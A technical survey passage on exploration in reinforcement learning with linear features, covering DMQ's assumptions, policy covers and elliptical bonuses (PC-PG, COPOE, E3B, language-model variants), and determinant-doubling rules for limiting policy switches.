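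### What the theorem assumes

Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, DMQ returns a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, using a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε. The target ε must be small compared with γ, 1/C, 1/d, 1/H and 1/K. The theorem's three main assumptions are that Q* is exactly linear in the features, that the gap γ is positive, and that a *low-variance condition* holds.

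In an infinite state space, even if the best action is better than the others in every state, the gaps could come arbitrarily close to zero, which would make the theorem empty. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked how Du and colleagues could compute γ also raised this problem. Du and colleagues replied with examples of tasks that have a positive gap. The reviewer found these significant and raised the paper's score, but still thought the assumption might be restrictive.

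The published paper describes one such class of tasks, in which a bad action in a good state leads to a bad state, and the agent can never leave the bad states or earn rewards there. Ties between actions don't reduce γ, because γ is the smallest positive gap. But a tiny gap in a single rarely visited state makes γ tiny. A second reviewer asked whether the bound could be improved when only a few gaps are small, and the reviews contain no answer.

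The low-variance condition limits how unevenly a policy's losses are spread over states by requiring the mean squared loss to be at most C times the square of the mean loss. Suppose one policy loses 0.001 in every state, while another loses 0.5 in 0.2% of the states and nothing elsewhere. Both lose 0.001 on average, but the mean squared loss is 0.000001 for the first policy, which satisfies the condition with C = 1, and 0.0005 for the second, which needs C = 500. DMQ needs the condition because the checks limit only the average loss, while the accuracy of the regression depends on the mean squared loss.

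Du and colleagues state the condition for deterministic policies, so C = 1 if the transitions are also deterministic. However, the first policy that DMQ stores acts at random, and the proof applies the condition to this policy too. Wang and colleagues require the condition for every policy, which is a strong requirement. In the building with ten junctions, a robot that turns right with probability q each time reaches the tenth junction on a fraction q⁹ of its trips. Any loss from that point on occurs only on those trips, so C would have to be at least 1/q⁹, and no finite C is large enough for every q.

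*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) shows that without such a condition, linearity of Q* alone is not enough, even if the agent has a simulator that can start from any state. Adding a positive gap is enough with such a simulator, but Wang and colleagues prove that it is not enough when the agent must start every episode from the beginning. In their tasks, one action among exponentially many is best almost everywhere, and each of the others ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least 1/2. The agent learns which action is best only if it happens to try it or survives to the last step, so it needs exponentially many episodes even though Q* is linear and the gap is at least 1/24.

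This result doesn't show that DMQ needs the low-variance condition when there are few actions. The original DMQ tries every action equally often, so the number of samples it needs grows with the number of actions, K, regardless. Wang and colleagues remove the dependence on K by choosing actions whose features are well spread out. They also prove a version of the theorem that replaces the low-variance condition with a limit on how heavy-tailed the feature distribution can be.

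Computation can also be an obstacle. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) prove that finding a policy nearly as good as the best in a class of greedy policies is NP-hard, even when the Q-functions of all policies in the class are linear. DMQ runs in polynomial time, but only under its extra assumptions.

### The price of reliable covariance estimates

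The agent has to estimate the true covariances from samples. According to *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), on the order of d log d/η² samples are typically enough to estimate a covariance matrix to within η in every direction, so the number of samples needed depends on how small η has to be.

The oracle's constraint allows ‖x‖² to reach ε_s/λ, so η must be well below λ to keep the resulting error in xᵀΣx well below ε_s. Du and colleagues therefore take N of order d/λ², which is d/ε¹² for their choice of λ = ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, N is about 10¹²·d episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their lemma on the number of alarms requires another factor of B², which is about 10⁵ when B = 322.

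Even these numbers are too optimistic, because ε = 0.1 is too large for the proof. The step from γ²ε/(5H) to γ²ε/(4H) leaves enough room for the sampling error only if ε is below about γ²/(20H), which is at most 0.05 because γ can't exceed 1. The requirement that ε₂/ε_s be at least d is stricter. For a task with two features, two steps, a gap of 0.5 and C = 1, it lowers ε to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which makes N close to 10⁶⁴. Nobody could run DMQ with these settings, but the theorem was a theoretical advance because earlier algorithms with such guarantees could not handle random transitions or relied on strong assumptions.

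The sample requirement is high largely because of the method of proof. Suppose a robot visits a corridor on a fraction p of its trips. After N trips, the observed frequency is typically off by about √(p/N), so about 1/p trips are enough to estimate p to the right order of magnitude. The general bound allows for an error of √(1/N), as if the robot visited the corridor often, so it requires about 1/p² trips.

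*Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) bounds the relative error instead. If the regulariser is at least of order d log n, a regularised sum of n sampled feature products lies between 1/3 and 5/3 of its expected value in every direction. Applied to DMQ, this suggests that N could be of order d/λ, which for ε = 0.1 means 10⁶·d episodes instead of 10¹²·d.

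Sampling error also makes the threshold inexact. Wang and colleagues set it at 8, measured against the sum of the stored covariances. They show that the true ratio is at most 24 when the estimated ratio is below 8, and at least 2 when the estimate is above 8. These bounds are enough for the proof, because a true ratio of at most 24 still limits the error and a true ratio of at least 2 still makes the determinant at least double.

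### When the values are only nearly linear

No amount of sampling helps if Q* isn't linear in the features. Suppose the robot can be at the left end of a corridor (x = −1), in the middle (x = 0) or at the right end (x = 1), and its features are φ = (1, x). Searching the shelves is worth 0.8 at both ends but only 0.6 in the middle, while driving home is worth 0.7 everywhere. The old policy visits the two ends equally often and never stops in the middle.

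The linear fit for searching is 0.8 at every position. It is exact in all the old states, and with enough trips the estimation error is practically zero. If a new policy visits only the middle, the feature covariance changes from diag(1, 1) to diag(1, 0). The covariance ratio is 1, so the oracle raises no alarm. The robot then chooses searching over driving home because the estimated reward is 0.8, but it gets 0.6. More trips to the ends would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

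The values in this example are close to linear, since a constant estimate of 0.7 for searching would be within 0.1 of the truth everywhere. But regression on the old states gives 0.8 instead, because 0.8 fits them perfectly. As in the example with the lift, the oracle misses the error because no function in its class has the right values in both the old and the new states.

The NeurIPS reviewer who named exact linearity as a limitation also asked whether DMQ would still return a nearly optimal policy if the best linear approximation were close to Q*. The reviews don't record an answer, and the published paper leaves the question for future work. A year later, Du, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, stated that DMQ can't handle approximation error. They proposed another recursive algorithm for deterministic transitions,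 which finds the optimal policy if the approximation error δ is small compared with the gap. For linear functions, their condition is

γ ≥ 4δ(√(2d log(16/γ²)) + 1).

With two features and a gap of 0.1, δ has to be below about 0.004. The factor of √d reflects a limit of the problem, not just of the proof. Using the technique of *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), they show that when the gap is 1, no algorithm with a polynomial number of episodes can in general tolerate an error much above 1/√d.

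The disagreement-based regression of Amortila and colleagues keeps distribution shift from magnifying such errors in reinforcement learning too, if the ratio of visitation probabilities is bounded. They point out that earlier lower bounds show this is impossible under weaker coverage conditions, which only limit how much errors grow from old states to new ones. A bound on the covariance ratio is one of these weaker conditions.

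In *Frozen Policy Iteration*, Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) replace the gap and low-variance conditions with the assumption that every policy's Q-function is within κ of a linear function. Their algorithm also fits observed returns and uses the feature covariance to decide where to explore. From each episode, it keeps only the return that followed the last poorly covered action. It then freezes the policy in well-covered states, so that old returns remain valid and the agent doesn't have to collect them again. The number of episodes that lose more than a chosen amount ε is at most of order d²H⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee holds only when ε is above a constant times √d·Hκ, so the approximation error is again multiplied by √d.

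Ke and colleagues also ran their algorithm on two simple balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum. On average over five random seeds, it performed better with freezing than without. Their proof requires deterministic transitions, although rewards and starting states may be random. With random transitions, a single episode can stay in well-covered states by luck, while other episodes that begin with the same action reach unfamiliar ones.

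## Policy covers and elliptical bonuses: marking individual states as unfamiliar

DMQ detects that a new policy leads to poorly covered states only after the agent has run it, and it flags the policy as a whole. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) instead tests individual state-action pairs and rewards the agent for reaching poorly covered ones, so the agent seeks them out while it is still choosing its next policy. The algorithm, Policy Cover-Policy Gradient (PC-PG), is a *policy gradient* method, meaning that it improves a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected return. Such methods explore badly on their own because, if the current policy almost never reaches a reward, small changes to it make no detectable difference to the return, and the agent can't tell which changes would improve it.

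### Known and unknown pairs

PC-PG keeps all its past policies in a *policy cover* and adds a new policy each round. The features now describe a state and an action together, so we write φ(s, a). A round goes as follows.

- The agent runs its newest policy, estimates that policy's feature covariance and adds it to a running total, Σ_cov = λI + Σ₀ + … + Σₙ.
- A pair is *known* if its elliptical score φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ_cov⁻¹ φ(s, a) is below a threshold β. Every other pair is *unknown* and earns a bonus of 1/(1 − γ), the largest return possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.
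- The agent trains its next policy on the reward plus the bonus. Each training episode begins with a randomly chosen policy from the cover, so the agent practises from all the places it has already learned to reach. In a state with unknown actions, the new policy picks one of them at random.

Suppose the total is Σ_cov = diag(100, 1). The pair with features (1, 0) then has a score of 1/100 = 0.01, and the pair with features (0, 1) has a score of 1/1 = 1. With a threshold of β = 0.1, the agent treats the first pair as known and gets a bonus for the second. A pair halfway between them, with features (0.71, 0.71), scores about 0.5 and also counts as unknown, because half of its squared length lies in the poorly covered direction.

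Σ_cov is a sum rather than an average, so scores fall as evidence accumulates. Each policy that always visits (0, 1) adds 1 to the second entry. After ten such policies, the entry is 11, the score is 0.09 and the bonus disappears. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the score is roughly one divided by the number of visits, and PC-PG rewards the agent for visiting pairs it has rarely visited.

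### Testing pairs and testing policies

The two kinds of test are closely related. The average score over the pairs a new policy visits equals the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ_cov^(−1/2) Σ_new Σ_cov^(−1/2), and the DSEC oracle uses the largest of these eigenvalues, apart from scaling. If the new policy visits only known pairs, the average score and the largest eigenvalue are both below β, so an oracle with the same threshold would not trigger either.

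The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose Σ_cov is again diag(100, 1), and a new policy visits (0, 1) once in 1,000 steps and (1, 0) otherwise. The eigenvalues are about 0.01 and 0.001, far below 0.1, so a test of the whole distribution raises no alarm. The rare pair still has a score of 1, so PC-PG marks it as unknown.

The more useful answer depends on what the agent does next. If the agent is only evaluating this policy, an error in one step out of 1,000 hardly matters. But if it is about to improve the policy, it may overestimate the value of the rare pair and start choosing it every time. Limiting the score protects against this because the error bound for a single pair is proportional to the square root of its score.

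An alarm in DMQ triggers a refit, whereas marking a state-action pair as unknown in PC-PG changes the agent's reward. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the bonus draws the agent towards places where the covariance ratio to the current cover is large. If a pair is marked unnecessarily, the agent therefore makes some wasted visits to it until it becomes known. The determinant argument used for DMQ also bounds how often the agent can find unknown pairs.

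### What PC-PG guarantees

The main theorem assumes a *linear Markov decision process* (linear MDP), in which the reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in φ(s, a). The Q-function of every policy is then linear too. This is a much stronger assumption than DMQ's, which only requires Q* to be linear, but PC-PG needs neither a gap between the best action and the others nor the low-variance condition. The bonus jumps from zero to its full size at the threshold, so it isn't linear in the features. PC-PG therefore subtracts the bonus for the current pair from the observed returns, fits a linear function to what remains, and adds the bonus back.

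Under this assumption, PC-PG finds a policy within ε of the best with high probability, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and the number of features. Agarwal and colleagues give a bound proportional to 1/ε¹¹ and 1/(1 − γ)¹⁵, so for ε = 0.1 the first factor alone is 10¹¹. Much of the bound's size comes from the strict threshold, β = ε²(1 − γ)²/(4W²), where W limits the length of the weights. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and W = 10, β is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so no feature vector of length 1 can become known until the cover holds about four million policies.

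A more general theorem does not assume linearity and adds a term for the *transfer error*. This is the mean squared error of the linear function that best fits the values on the cover's pairs, measured in the states that a good comparison policy visits, with actions chosen at random. The guarantee worsens by √(2Aε_bias)/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions and ε_bias is an upper bound on the transfer error.

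The earlier robot, which had only ever stopped at the two ends of a corridor, gives an example of transfer error. In the middle, its estimate for searching the shelves was 0.2 too high, and its estimate for driving home was exact. For a comparison policy that always stops in the middle, the transfer error is the average of the squared errors, 0.04 and 0, which is 0.02. Like the oracle, PC-PG would not detect this error, because the middle counts as known and earns no bonus.

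On the other hand, the transfer error does not count mistakes in states that the comparison policy never visits. Agarwal and colleagues describe a task in which going left always earns 0.5 and going right leads into a branching tree of states with arbitrary, misleading features. Describing this task as a linear MDP would take a number of features exponential in the depth of the tree. PC-PG still finds a policy worth at least 0.5 − ε, provided that the features in the tree have no overlap with those on the left. An algorithm that uses bootstrapping might overestimate the value of the tree and carry that error back to the first decision. Agarwal and colleagues know of no comparable guarantee for such algorithms, though they do not prove that one is impossible.

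### Two locks, a maze and a hill

In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues combined PC-PG with neural network policies and the training method proximal policy optimization (PPO). They dropped the threshold and used the score itself as the bonus. They compared this version with plain PPO and with PPO plus random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to imitate a second, randomly initialised one and gives a bonus where the imitation is poor.

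The hardest task was a pair of combination locks. The agent's first action takes it into one of two chains of length H. At every position in a chain, one of ten actions leads onwards and the other nine lead to a dead end. Each correct step gives a reward of −1/H and a dead end gives 0, so an agent that considers only immediate rewards learns to enter a dead end at once. Reaching the end of one chain gives a reward of 5, and reaching the end of the other gives 2. The table shows how often each method succeeded over 20 random seeds.

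| Method | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO + RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO with RND succeeded about half the time because it usually explored one chain to the end, after which its policy became almost deterministic and never returned to the other chain. PC-PG keeps its earlier policies, and together they covered both chains almost evenly.

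The locks were a favourable test for PC-PG, though. The features encoded everything relevant about the agent's state (its lock, position and time step) and nothing else. PC-PG also explored first without reward and then trained a separate policy on the reward, while PPO with RND had to explore and learn from the reward at the same time.

The other two tasks used rougher features. In a maze shown as an image, PC-PG computed its scores from a randomly initialised convolutional network. Over 10 million steps without reward, it visited a clearly larger share of the maze than the other two methods. In MountainCar, where every push incurs a small penalty and reaching the hilltop gives a reward of 100, PC-PG used ten random features and found a good policy with all five seeds. PPO with RND succeeded with only some of them, and plain PPO learned to do nothing.

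### Reusing old episodes until the policy has drifted

PC-PG is wasteful partly because it collects new episodes after every small policy update. COPOE, the algorithm in *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, reuses old episodes for a while. It multiplies each old return by the product of the per-step ratios of new to old action probabilities. This correction usually has too much variance to be useful in long episodes, but successive policies within COPOE's training loop differ very little, which keeps the variance manageable.

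Suppose each update changes the probability of any action by at most 1%, and an episode has ten steps. After six updates the correction factor is at most 1.01⁶⁰, or about 1.8. After seven it could exceed 2. The proof for COPOE shows that the factor stays below 2 for roughly (1 − γ)√K updates out of K, ignoring constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.9 and K = 10,000, one set of episodes lasts for ten updates, so the agent needs 1,000 sets instead of 10,000. COPOE collects new episodes after a fixed number of updates and doesn't measure the drift.

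The required K grows with 1/ε², so reusing data reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 1/ε, from order 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³. The most important other reason for the improvement over PC-PG's 1/ε¹¹ is that COPOE recomputes its bonus only when the determinant of the covariance has doubled, which happens about d log N times in N rounds.

COPOE also changes the bonus. PC-PG gives a pair no bonus once it counts as known, so by then the pair must be known well enough for the final target ε. This is why β is so small. COPOE gives known pairs a smaller bonus, proportional to the square root of the score, so the agent can keep refining its estimates for them. This allows COPOE to use a much larger threshold.

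For ε = 0.1, the accuracy-dependent factor falls from 10¹¹ to 10³. The bound still includes 1/(1 − γ)¹³, which is 10¹³ for γ = 0.9, so it is a theoretical result rather than a guide to how much data to collect. The best methods based on bootstrapping need on the order of 1/ε² samples in a linear MDP because they can reuse old data more freely, but their guarantee requires more than a small transfer error. As of 2021, it was an open question whether one algorithm could have both advantages.

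### A new covariance for every episode

PC-PG and COPOE assume that the agent faces the same environment in every episode. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) considered agents that enter a different environment each episode, such as a newly generated dungeon or another house. After enough houses, a covariance collected over all of training would mark every kitchen as known, even if the agent had not yet found the kitchen in the current house.

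Their method, E3B, starts each episode with C = λI and adds φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ for every state visited. The bonus for a new state is its elliptical score under C, so it measures novelty within the current episode only. If each state has its own feature and λ = 0.1, the first visit earns 10, the second 0.91 and the third 0.48. E3B typically uses between 256 and 1,024 features, and inverting such a large matrix at every step would be slow. Instead, it updates the inverse directly:

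C⁻¹ ← C⁻¹ − uuᵀ/(1 + b), where u = C⁻¹φ(s) and b is the bonus.

This takes a number of operations proportional to d² rather than d³, and made the computation about three times faster in practice.

The features come from an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that predicts the agent's action from the features of the states before and after it. Training the features and this network together tends to produce features that capture what the agent can influence and omit the rest. For example, a tree moving outside a window doesn't help predict whether a robot has just turned left.

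Henaff and colleagues tested E3B on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games with rare rewards. Nine tasks were mainly about navigation and seven about skills such as finding and using a magic wand. After 50 million training steps, with five seeds per task, E3B had better combined results than every other method tested. In VizDoom, a 3D game that the agent sees as images, E3B and two older methods solved both tasks with sparse rewards. In Habitat, which simulates real interiors, agents trained without any reward explored houses they had never seen. E3B revealed significantly more of each house than the three rival exploration methods, though this experiment used only three seeds.

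Henaff and colleagues replaced parts of E3B one at a time on MiniHack to find out which ones mattered. Results were significantly worse when the features came from a fixed random network or from the network that chose the agent's actions, and when the covariance covered the agent's whole lifetime instead of one episode. The same score formula can thus be useful or nearly useless, depending on the features and the reference data.

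### False novelty

An elliptical score measures novelty in the features, which may have little to do with novelty in the task. We can call it *false novelty* when irrelevant detail makes familiar states look unfamiliar.

Suppose a robot stays in one place for n steps. One feature marks the place, and another 500 contain random noise with an average square of 1. Once n is much larger than 500, the place contributes about 1/n to the score and the noise about 500/n. After 5,010 steps, the score is therefore about as high as it would have been after ten steps without the noise. The noise inflates the score even more before step 500, because every noise vector points partly in a direction that no earlier one covered. With a fixed number of features, the score eventually falls, but an episode may end long before that, and E3B then resets the covariance. If the features include a separate marker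 for every time step, the score never falls.

Shrinking the noise does little to reduce its effect on the score, because the score divides the squared noise by its covariance, which shrinks too. After 1,000 steps with λ = 0.1, noise at a tenth of its original size contributes only about 1% less. Noise drops out of the score only if its accumulated square stays below λ.

Henaff and colleagues found a real example of a time marker in MiniHack, where the observations include a step counter. NovelD, an earlier method with a bonus for states new to the episode, treated every observation as new and failed on all but two of the 16 tasks. They then based the novelty count on only part of each observation. Using just the agent's position, NovelD did very well on navigation but failed on every skill task, because picking up a wand and using it doesn't change where the agent is. Using just the game's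 text messages, it did well on the skill tasks but failed on most of the navigation tasks, where walking into a new room may produce no message. In these cases the features hid real novelty, as they did when the lift led to an upper corridor with the same features as the lower one.

A third version, which counted images of the map, succeeded in a set of six rooms with open doors but failed in the same rooms with closed doors. Opening a door changes a symbol on the map, so every place the agent had already visited counted as new again, and the agent earned more by returning to those places than by exploring further.

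Learned features reduce these problems without removing them. Many of the full game's 78 actions only produce a message. Trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper, for instance, produces a message about the missing shopkeeper. On the skill tasks, E3B's agent learned to collect such messages instead of exploring. Henaff and colleagues suspect that the inverse dynamics model kept the messages in the features because they reveal which action the agent took. No method could solve these tasks until they removed the useless actions, so any success on the seven skill tasks depends on this restriction.

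### Elliptical bonuses for language models

Researchers have since applied the same score to language models, which also learn by reinforcement when they practise on problems with checkable answers. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), these models explore mainly through random sampling of words and *entropy bonuses*, which keep a model from settling on one choice too early. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tried an elliptical bonus instead in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. Their features are the model's internal activations, averaged over all the words of a response and compressed to 512 numbers. Averaging over the response was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the activations at its end.

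They first left the model unchanged and used the score to decide which answers to check. The model writes many answers to a question, and the method repeatedly selects the one with the highest score relative to those already selected. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the average number of checks needed to find a correct answer by more than 50% on three sets of math problems and one set of programming tasks. In a small trial with protein sequences, the average number of checks fell from 240.3 to 6.7, although the checks used computer predictions of the protein's structure instead of laboratory tests.

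The gains depended on the quality of the features. Strong models nearly always benefited, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed to help when answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that such answers are often incoherent, so they look novel without being correct. If so, this would be the same kind of false novelty that the step counter produced.

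In a second experiment, they added the score to the reward during training. The covariance here includes the response being scored, so a response with score s relative to the others gets a bonus of s/(1 + s), which can't exceed 1 however unusual the response is. The method compares each response only with others in the current batch and keeps no record of earlier ones. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the resulting model was as likely to solve a problem within 80 attempts as a model with standard training was within 256. Standard training made the model worse than the original when it had many attempts. The bonus prevented this but slightly reduced performance when there were few attempts.

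The elliptical bonus is added to the reward for every response, so wrong answers can receive it too. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) instead rewards novelty only in correct answers, so incoherent wrong answers get no bonus. It measures novelty by how unlikely an answer's least predictable words are under a frozen earlier copy of the model, and doesn't use a covariance. This method gives no bonus on a problem that the model never solves, whereas an elliptical bonus would still favour attempts that differ from the rest.

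## Updating the policy when the determinant doubles

COPOE recomputes its bonus only when the determinant of the feature covariance has doubled. Other algorithms use the same condition to decide when to change the policy itself. Frequent changes can take a lot of time and work, because computing a new policy may require a long optimisation and, in medicine, experts have to approve each revision of a treatment plan. But an agent that changes its policy too rarely keeps acting on estimates that its newer data could improve.

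The rule comes from research on *linear bandits*, problems in which each episode is a single decision. The agent picks an action with features φ and receives a reward of φᵀθ* plus noise. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proposed an algorithm called OFUL, which searches the error ellipse for the weights and action that together predict the highest reward. This optimism makes the agent try actions that might be good, but the search is slow, so the paper adds a version that keeps its weights until the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last search. In a test with two features, this version had similar *regret* (the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action) and needed about 350 times less computation.

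The 2011 rule was originally meant to save computation. *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019) instead aims to limit the number of policy changes, and its methods compared favourably with the 2011 rule in experiments.

### Why the determinant limits how stale a policy can be

In the first robot example, the matrix G (λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the data) was diag(100, 2), so its determinant was 200. Another 100 left trips would make it diag(200, 2), and two more right trips would make it diag(100, 4). Either would double the determinant to 400. The left trips would reduce the error ellipse's width by a factor of √2, and the right trips would reduce its length by the same factor.

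The general argument compares G at the last update, G_old, with G now, G_new. The eigenvalues of G_old^(−1/2) G_new G_old^(−1/2) measure how much the evidence has grown in different directions. New data can only add to G, so none of these eigenvalues is below 1. Their product is the factor by which the determinant has grown, so the largest can't exceed that factor. If the determinant hasn't doubled, the evidence hasn't doubled in any direction, and the ellipse is at most √2 times wider than it would be with the latest data. This ignores the bracket in the error bound, which changes slowly. In the regret bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, waiting until the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C therefore multiplies the main term by only √(1 + C).

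The agent can track this growth without computing a determinant, because each new observation multiplies the determinant by one plus its elliptical score, φᵀG⁻¹φ. Triggering an update therefore takes many familiar states or a few unfamiliar ones.

The determinant can also double when no single direction has improved much. With ten features, it doubles when the evidence grows by 7% in every direction, which narrows the ellipse by about 3%. Updating then is safe but brings little benefit.

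### Counting the updates over many episodes

Two groups independently extended the rule to linear MDPs, where a policy makes H decisions per episode. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021) did so in *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process*, and Wang, Zhou and Gu (2021) did so in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints*. Both started from LSVI-UCB, which fits Q-values by ridge regression, bootstrapping from the last step back to the first, and adds a bonus proportional to the square root of the elliptical score. LSVI-UCB recomputes its policy before every episode.

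The version by Wang, Zhou and Gu keeps a matrix G_h for each step h and a copy of all H matrices from the last update. Before each episode, it checks whether any determinant has grown by more than a factor of η since then. If so, it refits every step on all the data, adopts the resulting policy and saves new copies. Otherwise it runs the old policy again.

The argument that bounds the number of exploration policies in DMQ, applied to the product of all H determinants, also bounds the number of updates N. This product starts at λ^(dH) and grows by more than a factor of η at each update, so after N updates it is at least η^N λ^(dH).

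Feature vectors have length at most 1, so K episodes add at most K to the sum of the eigenvalues of each G_h. For a given sum, the product of the eigenvalues is largest when they are all equal, so each determinant is at most (λ + K/d)^d. Together, these limits give

η^N λ^(dH) ≤ (λ + K/d)^(dH), and therefore N ≤ (dH / log η) · log(1 + K/(λd)).

For d = 10 features, H = 20 steps, η = 2, λ = 1 and K = 100,000 episodes, the bound is

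(200 / 0.693) × log(10,001) ≈ 2,657.

The agent therefore changes its policy at most once every 38 episodes on average. With ten times as many episodes, the bound would increase by only 664 updates. Most of the allowed updates come early, and the bound exceeds the number of episodes until about episode 1,440. For a linear bandit, where H = 1, the bound is of order d log T after T rounds, which matches the result in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020).

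A larger η means fewer updates and a larger possible regret. Wang, Zhou and Gu show how to choose η for a fixed budget of updates. In this example, a budget of 500 updates requires an η of about 40, which makes the main term of the regret bound √40 ≈ 6.3 times as large as with constant updating. With η = 2, the term is 1.4 times as large.

The regret bound is too loose to be useful at this scale. It is of order √(d³H³T), where T = KH is the total number of steps. That comes to 4 million here, even without constants and logarithms, but an agent that can earn at most 1 per step can't have a regret above 2 million.

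Wang, Zhou and Gu also analysed a fixed schedule with evenly spaced updates. To reach the same order of regret, it needs about √(K/d) updates, which is only 100 in the example. This number grows much faster with K than the determinant rule's logarithmic bound but, ignoring constants, exceeds that bound only after about 240 million episodes. The determinant rule's theoretical advantage may therefore not appear in any realistic amount of training.

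Lower bounds limit how far a better rule could reduce the number of updates. Gao and colleagues prove that with at least 100 features, an agent that uses deterministic policies and changes them at most dH/(100 log d) times loses at least KH/4 in some linear MDP. The proof uses a combination lock, where each new policy can test only a few of the possible actions. For d = 100 and H = 20, this rules out only agents that make four changes or fewer. In *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023) prove a lower bound of order dH for two broader classes of tasks and show that determinant doubling works there with order dH log K changes, which leaves a gap of log K. The logarithm isn't necessary when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, Qiao,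 Yin and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm that explores in stages and eliminates poor policies, and it needs only order HSA log log T changes for S states and A actions.

### New information without a new policy

The determinant rule compares the agent's current data with its data at the last update, rather than comparing two policies. If the robot keeps turning left, the determinant doubles after another 100 trips, even though neither the robot's policy nor its visitation distribution has changed. The DSEC oracle would compute a covariance ratio of about 1 between the old trips and the new ones, so it would not trigger.

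A real shift makes the determinant grow faster. If the robot starts turning right on 90% of its trips, the determinant doubles after two or three trips. But the rule can detect this only after the robot has made those trips, and it doesn't check where the next policy will lead. The optimistic bonus is designed to steer that policy towards poorly covered states.

The rule also responds slowly when the environment changes. Suppose parcels stop arriving in the left corridor after the robot has made 10,000 left trips. If the robot keeps turning left, it needs about 10,000 more trips to double the determinant. Even then, the refit averages the old returns with the new ones, so it predicts about one parcel per trip when there are now none.

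### A benchmark on games, robots and simulated patients

*A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such rules help deep agents. Each agent had two copies of its networks. One copy trained continuously, while the other chose the actions and collected the data. A switching rule determined when to overwrite the acting copy with the trained one.

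The tasks were 56 Atari games, six robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, and a simulator of sepsis treatment in intensive care. Agents for the games and the sepsis task learned with Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning, and those for the robots learned with soft actor-critic, which handles continuous actions. Each experiment used three random seeds, and the study compared five rules.

- The *covariance rule* describes a state by the signs of random projections of its raw inputs and appends the action. It keeps one matrix for each time step of the episode. Xu and colleagues found determinants "particularly inaccurate" on complex tasks, so their rule switches when the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix has doubled.
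- The *visit-count rule* switches when the number of visits to any state-action pair reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It uses the same random signs to group similar states.
- The *action rule* switches when the two copies choose sufficiently different actions on a sample of states.
- The *feature-similarity rule* compares the last hidden layers of the two networks on 512 recent states. It switches when their average cosine similarity falls to a threshold.
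- The *fixed interval* switches every 1,000 steps.

The score combines reward with the number of switches. Let R₀ and C₀ be the reward and the number of switches in ordinary training, and let R and C be the same quantities under the rule. The score is

ln(max(C₀/C, 1)) if R > (1 − 0.2 · sign(R₀)) · R₀, and 0 otherwise.

If R₀ is positive, a rule scores only if it keeps more than 80% of the reward. A rule that does so with one-thousandth as many switches scores ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91. The table gives the average scores.

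| Rule | Atari | MuJoCo | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | 3.61 | 8.20 | 9.63 |
| Fixed interval | 3.15 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Covariance | 2.11 | 4.83 | 8.88 |
| Action | 2.82 | 3.45 | 4.16 |
| Visit count | 1.81 | 1.92 | 0.00 |

The covariance rule did worse than the fixed interval on both Atari and MuJoCo. It beat the fixed interval on the sepsis task, but that result is weak evidence. A random policy averages a reward of 13 out of 15 on that task, and the reward test required only 80% of the maximum, or 12. An agent that acted at random and never switched would therefore have passed the test and won. The covariance rule's score of 8.88 shows that it switched rarely, but is almost no evidence of whether it switched at the right times.

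On MuJoCo, the covariance rule switched policies too often. Xu and colleagues repeated the scoring with permitted reward losses from 0% to 90%, and the rule scored 4.83 at every level from 10% upwards. It therefore seems to have kept nearly all the reward on all six robots, but it cut the number of switches only about 125-fold on a typical robot.

On Atari, both the covariance rule and the fixed interval lost a lot of reward in some games. When the permitted loss rose from 20% to 90%, the covariance rule's score increased from 2.11 to 4.35 and the fixed interval's from 3.15 to 5.03. The fixed interval did better at both limits, and the learning curves show many more switches for the covariance rule.

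### Is the eigenvalue to blame?

The smallest eigenvalue is an obvious place to look for problems because the proofs don't use it. Gao and colleagues compute the smallest eigenvalue of a different matrix, 2G_new⁻¹ − G_old⁻¹. This eigenvalue is negative exactly when the evidence has more than doubled in some direction. The determinant has then more than doubled too, so their *directional test* has the same limit on the number of updates as the determinant test. It also avoids an update when the evidence has grown by just over 7% in each of ten directions, which is enough to double the determinant.

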